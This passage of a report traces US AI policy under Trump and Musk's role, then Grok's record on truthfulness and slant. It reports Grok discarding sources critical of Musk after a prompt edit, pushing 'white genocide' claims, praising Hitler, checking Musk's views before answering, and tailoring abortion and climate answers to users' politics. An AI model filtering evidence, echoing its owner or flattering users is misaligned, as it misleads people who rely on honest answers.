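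Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who generally opposes AI regulation, also thought Musk might have influence. He told Fortune (2024) that Trump could ask Musk who should lead the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the government.

Others were less sure which position Musk would take. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) described him as having "two very different personas" on AI regulation, which would conflict over the Energy Department's work with Anthropic to check that Claude would not help people build nuclear weapons at home. Musk had warned about such disasters for years, but the refusals that prevent them look a lot like what he and others on the right call censorship.

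The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) was more pessimistic, predicting that Trump would radically scale back federal efforts to define best practices for AI companies. That prediction proved closer to what happened.

### The repeal of Biden's order

President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 covered both meanings of AI safety. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Trump revoked the entire order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*).

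Musk probably had little to do with the repeal. In December 2023, seven months before Musk endorsed him, Trump had promised both the repeal and a ban on using AI to censor Americans. If Musk objected in private, he did not change the outcome. The repeal may also have done little harm to safety, since Tegmark had told Davies that Biden's order was "quite weak regulation" and that repealing it would not make much difference.

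Musk was willing to contradict the president on AI in those months, at least when his competitor OpenAI stood to gain. The day after the inauguration, Trump stood beside Sam Altman to announce Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, and Musk publicly claimed that its backers did not have the money. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had tried to block an OpenAI data centre deal in the United Arab Emirates unless it included xAI.

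### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed a summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting where Musk had asked for a referee. Vance opened by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

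Vance made two arguments against safety regulation. The first was that the companies demanding regulation most aggressively are often the ones already ahead, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a serious argument, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a small one. But it fits Musk's record badly. In 2024 Musk, a latecomer to the AI market, supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, the market leader, opposed it.

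The second part was about censorship. Vance recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. The conflation appeared in a mild form when he moved straight from powerful companies that might use AI to "censor or control users' thoughts" to the companies asking for safety rules, as if they were the same people with the same purpose.

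Vance supported protecting children from online predators, but distinguished this from stopping adults from reading what a government considers misinformation. He promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him acknowledging that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

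It is unclear whether Musk had any part in the speech. CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?* (2025), a commentary, describes his passivity as strange, given that he usually got what he wanted from Trump. Two days after Vance spoke, Musk warned a conference of governments in Dubai by video that an AI designed to pursue diversity at all costs might decide there were too many men in power and execute them. At the end of the month he told Joe Rogan that he put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. He was still warning of catastrophe on podcasts while the administration he served was telling other governments to worry less.

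### The cuts and the new name

Musk's main job in Washington was to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort, although the White House told a court that he was formally only an adviser. DOGE was pushing out probationary employees across the government. These were mostly recent hires, who are easier to dismiss. The AI Safety Institute was about a year old, so most of its staff were on probation.

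On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the safety institute's parent agency, expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) put the number at up to 500 of about 3,400 employees and concluded that the safety institute was "effectively done for". But Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025) counted only 73 dismissals in early March, 42 of them in the offices that handle subsidies for chip factories and none among technical staff.

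Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) could not establish whether anyone had targeted the safety institute for its work or whether its staff were just easy to fire. The second explanation fits better, since new employees across the government faced the same threat and the institute's technical staff kept their jobs. Axios did not report who spared them, so it is unclear whether Musk was involved. Either way, his cost-cutting campaign endangered the federal body closest to the independent referee he had proposed at Bletchley Park. According to Fortune, neither xAI nor Tesla had signed up to work with the institute, though OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let it test their models.

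At about the same time, NIST changed its instructions to the institute's outside research partners. A new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. The earlier version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behaviour in models. The removal of "safety" as well as "fairness" suggests that the administration objected to more than that work.

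In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship but kept the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks. People outside Trump's and Musk's circles had also wanted to drop the word "safety". Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had said in February that he would again propose calling it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and earlier legislation to rename it had support from both parties.

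By then Musk had left the government, where he had been a special employee until late May. In the first week of June, he and Trump quarrelled publicly over a spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies.

### "Preventing Woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the quarrel. At the signing he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as continuing the January reversal of Biden's policies.

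The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
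- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The second principle is weaker than the order's title suggests. It bans only intentional partisan judgements, so it would not cover an unintended lean that came from the raters. It also permits an intentional slant if the developer discloses it. The ban would apply equally to a company that instructed its chatbot to be anti-woke and one that trained it to be progressive.

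Anyone who had followed Musk would have recognised much of the language.

| | Musk | Executive Order 14319 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the aim | "Maximum truth-seeking AI" | "Truth-seeking", the first principle |
| Misgendering | Chatbots rated it worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone | A model said not to do it even to stop a nuclear apocalypse |
| Gemini's images | An AI told to pursue diversity at any cost might kill people | A model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings |
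| What is at stake | Human survival | Reliable answers |

Musk was using the misgendering example well before the order. The March 2025 article on NIST's new instructions mentions that he often cited it. The order shares some of his phrases, but the difference in the table's last row matters more. Musk sees a chatbot that ranks avoiding misgendering above preventing nuclear war as an early sign of a machine that might kill us, while the order presents the same answer as evidence of a defective product. Its drafters kept his complaint about woke AI but left out his reason for calling it deadly.

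### Who wrote it

By 2025 Musk's examples were in common use on the right, so similar wording does not show that he influenced the order. *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, instead called David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, the "architects" of the order. Michigan Public likewise reported that policies against incidents like Gemini's had become a focus for the two men.

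Sacks credited Christopher Rufo, the conservative activist best known for his campaign against critical race theory. According to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, Sacks wrote on X that when people asked him how to define "woke", he had told them to call Rufo. City Journal, a conservative magazine to which Rufo contributes, praised Trump, Sacks and the White House's AI team for the order.

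Musk's ideas could have reached the drafters through Sacks, who had worked with him at PayPal in its early days, or Krishnan, who had helped him at Twitter after he bought it. But Marc Andreessen had been making the same complaint to the same circle, telling a podcast in December 2024 that Google's slant was "100% intentional". Since Musk was out of government and on bad terms with Trump, the best-supported account is that Sacks and Krishnan designed the order with Rufo's help, and that Musk at most made the argument popular.

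### How agencies must apply it

The White House budget office issued its instructions in December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Every new request for a language model must include contract terms on both principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts before extending them.

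Agencies must request four things from every vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example if the public will talk to the model. This can include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of political bias tests, such as tests that ask a model matching questions about opposing sides. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work.

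If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce the two principles, so the rules reached ordinary procurement.

Vought's memo sets no passing score for neutrality and requires no test. It repeats the second principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the rule look more even-handed than the order it implements. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

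Critics saw the order as another kind of censorship. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, argued that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable by withholding contracts from companies that did not share the government's idea of truth. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led the Twitter ethics team that Musk dismissed, said the administration put anything it disliked into a "pejorative pile of woke", according to *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order*.

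The danger is real but limited. The order states that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...", a passage that Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) also quotes. A buyer may reasonably ask for an accurate product, but a company is unlikely to maintain one set of opinions for the government and another for everyone else, so a condition on sales could also change what the public hears. Companies can comply by disclosure instead, which reduces that pressure.

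The guidance also resembles AB 587, the California law on content moderation reports that X Corp. had fought in court. Vought lets federal agencies ask AI companies which outputs they block, though a company can avoid these questions by not selling to the government. Still, a conservative who thought California's reporting requirement was a first step towards censorship had some reason to be uneasy about the federal guidance.

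### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the day Trump signed the order. Most of its more than 90 recommendations aimed to speed up AI development by cutting rules and building data centres. On speech, the plan recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks, and having the renamed institute check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

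But the plan also addressed some catastrophic risks. It warned that the most powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it asked the renamed institute to work with developers to evaluate their models for these risks. It also recommended that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Such screening would make it harder to assemble a dangerous virus, even if every chatbot's safeguards failed.

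The plan also acknowledged that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. This passage resembled Tegmark's and Musk's warnings, but its stated reason for the research was the more practical one that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan did not treat a permanent loss of human control as a danger in its own right, and its recommendations on testing relied on cooperation, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties.

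### Grok goes to work for the government

Musk's company benefited from the administration's enthusiasm for AI, regardless of what happened to his ideas. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data. That would have been a serious conflict of interest if Musk was involved in the decision. The sources also said that DOGE staff had told Homeland Security officials to use Grok, which the department denied.

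On 14 July the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic. It had made a similar one with OpenAI in June. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler on X the week before, but all four companies received the same ceiling, so the award is poor evidence of favouritism. The purchase of Grok for civilian agencies raises more suspicion. WIRED reported that officials had dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the Hitler posts. It later reported on an internal email in which staff were told to restore Grok "ASAP" on the White House's instructions. In September the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, offered agencies Grok for 42 cents each over 18 months. The price was not unusual, since OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their chatbots for a dollar and Google for 47 cents.

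In August, more than 30 advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They argued that Grok's record of antisemitic and false answers showed it could not meet the standard of truth-seeking and neutrality in the administration's own order. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, raised similar concerns in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked whether Musk had gained improperly from his time in government.

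The order cited three bad answers from other companies' models as a reason for federal action. By that standard, the officials who restored Grok after it praised Hitler should at least have explained their decision publicly. The praise did not necessarily make Grok unlawful to buy, because the guidance did not exist yet, and it later allowed vendors to correct a violation before losing a contract.

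The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would run on the department's networks. The announcement came during an international outcry over sexualised images that Grok had made of women and children. Hegseth said the Pentagon wanted AI without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and promised that it would "not be woke". He was stretching the word to cover limits on the use of AI in war, such as a developer's refusal to let its model choose targets, which has nothing to do with DEI. Some of these limits exist to keep people in control of weapons, the problem that Musk's donation had paid researchers to study in 2015.

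### How far each concern got

The Trump administration turned Musk's complaint about political slant in AI into a purchasing rule with deadlines, contract terms and a penalty, though nobody can say precisely what counts as compliance. It only partly adopted his concern about catastrophe, through a programme of research and voluntary testing aimed mainly at weapons and cyberattacks. It made no rule about machines escaping human control, the danger he had talked about most.

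In 2026 the administration prepared an order on government review of advanced models before release, out of concern that they could enable devastating cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Trump dropped it in May after Sacks told him that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them in the race with China, according to *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. OpenAI had supported the outline of the order, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favoured AI regulation.

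Sacks objected over speed and China, not censorship, which probably explains the difference between the two outcomes better than anything Musk did. The order against woke AI required some paperwork from companies, offended few of Trump's supporters and delayed no models. Any serious policy on catastrophe would need the power to delay models, and Trump was still refusing to slow AI down in September 2026.

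## 2025 to 2026: Grok's record on truthfulness and political slant

xAI had struggled for five months to keep its own promise of "truth-seeking" AI when the Trump administration made truth-seeking a condition of federal AI purchases. Between February and July 2025, users caught Grok ignoring evidence about Musk, changing the subject to South African politics, praising Hitler, and looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The cause was usually the system prompt or other text given to the model just before it answered, not its training.

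### Four incidents in 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. A week later, users who read its system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported the explanation from Igor Babuschkin, by then a co-founder of xAI. He said that an employee had added the line without asking anybody, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

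Grok often searches the web and X before it answers, and the instruction made it discard one kind of result. It could therefore mislead people without saying anything false. Someone who asked which public figures spread the most misinformation would have got an answer based only on the remaining sources. Nolan also asked Grok the question about Musk, and it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation". Babuschkin argued that the system had worked because xAI let users read the prompt. This was a fair argument, since users would have struggled to find such a line in a secret prompt.

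On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide", the false claim that South Africa's white farmers are being exterminated, even when they had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes Grok's reply to a question about another player's salary. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok applied this instruction even to unrelated questions.

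Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's process for reviewing prompts. IT-Online reported that the company promised more checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. Grok had also questioned the established death toll of the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not yet said whether the same change was responsible, but xAI later said that it was.

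Musk may have known nothing about either change, but for the second time in three months, one person had been able to alter Grok's answers to everyone on X without a colleague's approval. A company worried about people misusing powerful AI needs better control over its own staff.

The third incident began with an intentional change by xAI. Fortune (2025) and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) report that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated the code that prepares material for the version of Grok on X. For the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

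xAI removed the line about political incorrectness on 8 July, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, but its apology later that week gave a different cause. It blamed old code that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. By xAI's account, the code had brought back instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The Post Millennial quotes the company as saying that the fault was independent of the underlying model.

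This explanation is plausible, because Grok is likely to produce more antisemitism if its instructions tell it to match antisemitic posts above its reply. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are only predicting the next word. The line about political incorrectness was in use for about two days before the worst posts, so it was probably not enough to cause them by itself, though it may have made them worse. xAI evidently believed its own account, because it restored permission for politically incorrect answers on 15 July.

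Fortune had said it was unclear whether Musk was driving these changes. He largely settled the question on 12 July in a post reproduced by Maginative. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a woke chatbot and MechaHitler, and that the underlying model contained too much "garbage".

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. Users noticed that when they asked it about contested political subjects, it searched X for Musk's posts and then agreed with him. Jeremy Howard, a software developer, got the same result in new conversations, according to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*. No published instruction told it to do this. xAI's explanation was that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for those of the company or its owner.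 *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a line that xAI added to the X version's prompt on 12 July, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI may well have been telling the truth when it said that nobody planned this. But an AI that settles a question by checking what its owner thinks is not seeking the truth, and this habit was harder to spot than a bad line in a prompt, because users saw it only in the record of Grok's searches.

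### What the instructions did to Grok's answers

These incidents do not show whether xAI's ordinary changes also moved Grok's politics. The *New York Times* tested this by asking Grok 41 political questions written by the research organisation NORC, using xAI's service for developers. It repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Because the questions stayed the same, the test could isolate the effect of the system prompts.

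By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Some individual answers, from the Times's tests and X, changed completely.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
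|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Declined to say "without neutral statistics" (16 May prompt) | The left has been linked to more violent incidents (6 July prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |

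*Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (Here & Now, 2025) reports that Grok's answer about civilisation changed after Musk complained and said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer, low birth rates, is one of Musk's main worries. Neither answer can be checked as a fact, so the change made Grok agree more with its owner but did not make it more accurate.

The question about violence is partly factual. In June Grok had told an X user that right-wing violence tends to be more deadly, which several studies support, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Its later answer was about the number of incidents, not deaths. The two claims could both be true, and a truth-seeking chatbot would give both figures and explain the difference. Musk was entitled to distrust Grok's sources, and an instruction to demand good evidence for unpopular claims is reasonable.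 But nobody had produced new evidence about violence between May and July, so the only change was to Grok's instructions.

The Times also tested the version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without X's instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. A few lines of instructions therefore probably accounted for most of the difference between the public Grok and its rivals, at least in the summer of 2025. A third of the answers had moved left, which suggests that xAI could not precisely control the effect of those instructions. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok back toward neutrality.

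The published prompts did not reveal every change to Grok. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a 2026 paper on how far chatbots validate pseudo-science, tested Grok 4 with a prompt containing ethnonationalist claims. In October 2025 the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The developers' version averaged 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the jump to an unannounced configuration change, and notes that Musk reposted a claim about updated system prompts on 7 November. Researchers who test only the developers' version could miss such changes in the version most of the public sees.

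### How Americans rated it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of 24 AI models from eight companies. Each model answered 30 political questions, and 10,007 people compared the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names. This produced 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

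*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models were perceived as the most slanted, with a lean four times that of Google's. xAI's ranked second among both Democrats and Republicans, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. These results support part of Musk's complaint about OpenAI but contradict his claim to offer the alternative. They also suggest that Google, which he attacked over Gemini's images, had the best record on this measure.

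In a second round, on models released by late summer 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-slanted. Hall reported this in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, where he also disclosed paid advisory work for Meta and a16z crypto on unrelated matters. The result seems to conflict with the Times's finding that xAI had pushed Grok to the right by July. They could both be correct if Hall's team used the version of Grok for developers, which lacks X's instructions, as researchers usually do.

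The researchers also found that simply telling a model to take a neutral stance reduced the slant people saw in its answers. The answers also expressed more uncertainty, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using the model. Critics of woke AI could reasonably ask why companies had not already given their models this instruction.

### The newest models

Grok's political position had probably changed by 2026. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as union organising and sanctuary cities, increasing the pressure to take a stand at each stage. Three language models scored the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Grok averaged −7.81, while the other seven models' averages ranged from 24.79 to 38.64.

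Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios (standard deviation 30.83) that its average was not significantly different from zero. But zero may not be the right centre. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, the judges scored it at +15.5. Measured from that score, Grok would be about 23 points to the right, and the other models between 9 and 23 points to the left. This correction is only a rough guide because it depends on a single control reply, but it suggests Grok was about as far from the centre as the most left-leaning of its rivals.

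A study of Sweden's 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), compared six models on 107 political propositions. Grok's answers had the weakest correlation with the others' (0.627 on average, against 0.823 for Gemini). On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92, close to the +2 of two parties on the right, while the other models averaged +0.79. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. Grok did differ from its rivals by then, but on repeal the other models' average also leaned the same way as those parties, which does not fit the idea that they simply repeat progressive opinion.

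*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it tested whether chatbots change their answers to suit the user. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, an imaginary user revealed a political view, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored each answer and recorded whether the system took a position. The table gives the results for the four American companies. Google's results are for its open model, Gemma, not Gemini.

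| | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to take a position on abortion | 85% | 7% | 92% | 100% |
| Average positions taken, by group of users (0 = always illegal, 10 = always legal) | 0.07 to 4.05 | 4.82 to 8.40 | Moderate | None |
| Climate answers to strong sceptics (10 = scientific consensus) | 6.78 | 9.98 | 9.82 | 9.47 |
| Climate answers to users who strongly accept the science | 8.35 | 10.00 | 9.94 | 10.00 |

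The results raise concerns about all four companies. OpenAI instructs its models not to have an agenda, but GPT-5.5 gave liberals strongly liberal answers and strong conservatives a compromise. Anthropic publishes a score for even-handedness, but Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and hardly ever in its answers to anyone else. Gemma refused to take a side on abortion regardless of who asked, and avoided about half of the climate sceptics' questions.

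Grok's results on climate change matter most for its claim to be truth-seeking, because the question has a well-established answer. When Grok knew nothing about the user, it scored 9.64. It sided outright with climate sceptics in between a fifth and a third of its answers to them, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. GPT-5.5 and Claude stayed close to the scientific consensus with all users. Grok was also the only system to adjust its answers about guns based on a user's views on abortion. However, it condemned Nazism every time, even to a user who sympathised with it.

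Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude as judges, though both were also among the systems he tested. The main results held when he repeated the analysis with each judge alone. The AI scores also correlated reasonably well (0.74) with a human coder's on 700 classifications. He tested the versions offered to developers, so Grok on X may behave differently.

### Why the tests disagree

Over about two years, researchers placed Grok on the left, near the centre and on the right. Grok changed during that time, but the tests also measured different things.

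A forced-choice questionnaire shows which option a model picks when it cannot explain or decline. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models gave substantively different answers when they had to choose from the Political Compass Test's four options than when they could write freely. Results also depend on what models are asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models a Swiss election questionnaire and real Swiss referendums. According to Timoneda's summary, most leaned left on the questionnaire but voted like moderates on 48 referendums.

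Human ratings measure how an answer looks to the public, which is the right test of whether people will trust a chatbot. But a true statement can look partisan, and Hall accepts that what users see as neutral may not be correct. He also objects to companies using their own models to grade their neutrality, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, partly because AI graders often disagree with Americans.

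A prompt experiment like the Times's shows how far an instruction moved a model, but not whether its original position was right. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared two ways of constructing prompts on Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.4 mini, and reported that the wording of the test questions can also distort the result.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 conversations about abortion, half with liberals and half with conservatives, and researchers score its answers from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). It declines to take a side in 80 of them. In the other 20, its answers to ten liberals score 9 and its answers to ten conservatives score 1. If a questionnaire forces it to agree or disagree that abortion should be legal, it agrees and is placed on the left. Human raters shown its usual reply, a paragraph giving both sides, call it neutral. To find that it tells people what they want to hear,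 researchers have to run an experiment that varies the user's politics.

Averages can hide this too. Scoring each refusal as 5 gives an average of (80 × 5 + 10 × 9 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 5.0, which looks perfectly balanced. If a new version lowers the ten liberals' scores from 9 to 4.5 and changes nothing else, the average falls only to 4.55.

Something similar happened to Grok. Timoneda compared saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 with Grok 4.3's answers that July. The average score, with refusals counted as 5, barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. But the scores for answers to strongly liberal users fell from an average of 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still shifted its answers towards conservative users. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended this, though it fits what Musk had said he wanted.

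Automatic measures of political slant can also mistake a relevant fact for support. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its own model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) notes that early studies found the encyclopedia framed further to the right than Wikipedia and less neutral on politicians. In the paper's opening example, both sites report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A political text classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at nearly 100% for Grokipedia's sentence and nearly zero for Wikipedia's. The added description is accurate, though a writer can still slant an article by choosing which true facts to include.

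### "Grok must win"

Musk launched a test version of Grok 4.2 in February 2026 and posted many screenshots on X comparing it to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He wrote that "Grok must win" or an "insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI" would rule over people. Newsmax listed several of the answers he was proud of. Grok answered no when asked whether the United States was built on stolen land, while the other chatbots treated the question as complicated. It called affirmative action racist and answered yes when asked whether "White Pride" was acceptable. Musk also shared a post by Katie Miller, the wife of a senior White House official, that praised Grok as the only chatbot to answer no when asked whether schools should teach critical race theory.

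The best defence of Grok is that its rivals hedge on questions that have answers. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall, who does not defend Grok's record, cites this as the kind of weakness that an obsession with neutrality produces. Miranda Devine, a conservative columnist, made a similar point about ChatGPT in *It's time to take a stand against 'woke AI'*. She reports that it refused to misgender Caitlyn Jenner even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, and that Grok agreed to. Grok's answer was better on almost any moral view, and a chatbot that can't say so has a real fault.

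In most of Musk's other examples, a flat "yes" or "no" does not prove that a chatbot is truthful. Whether schools should teach critical race theory is a policy question, so "no" is an opinion. Whether affirmative action is racist depends on whether "racist" covers any unequal treatment by race or only treatment meant to keep a group down. The question about stolen land does involve facts, but a flat "yes" or "no" would mislead people, because the United States bought some land and took other land by force or by breaking treaties. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation to the Sioux for the taking of the Black Hills. The chatbots that called the matter complicated were therefore closer to the truth on this question.

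A one-word answer leaves no room for evidence or doubt, so it is easy to share but hard to check. xAI had recognized this problem. Its 2025 system prompt for Grok 4, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan" view instead. By that standard, Grok should have avoided several of the answers Musk shared.

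The public shows little sign of wanting such answers. In Hall's research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers highest for quality when they saw them as unslanted. Musk had boasted that Grok was the only chatbot that didn't equivocate, but by July a later version was declining to take a position on abortion 85% of the time, compared with 7% for OpenAI's chatbot.

Musk's slogan also turned a complaint about political slant into a reason to develop Grok faster. If the wrong AI would rule over people, then Grok has to surpass it, and any delay for safety testing helps Grok's rivals. Musk had reasoned similarly about Google in 2015, when he was worried about extinction. Devine praised Grok as "the morally superior AI" but concluded, more cautiously, that no important decision should be left to any AI, because a machine can't be held accountable.

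## 2025 to 2026: safety work inside xAI and the rules it accepted or fought

xAI's first written plan for preventing a catastrophe did not apply to any model it had built or was building. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February 2025, covered only future models "not currently in development". It dealt with two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, xAI was mainly concerned with requests that might lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The draft had no rules on offensive language, misinformation or political opinion. On paper, the company had separated catastrophic risk from most content safeguards, much as SB 1047 had.

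### Four versions of the plan

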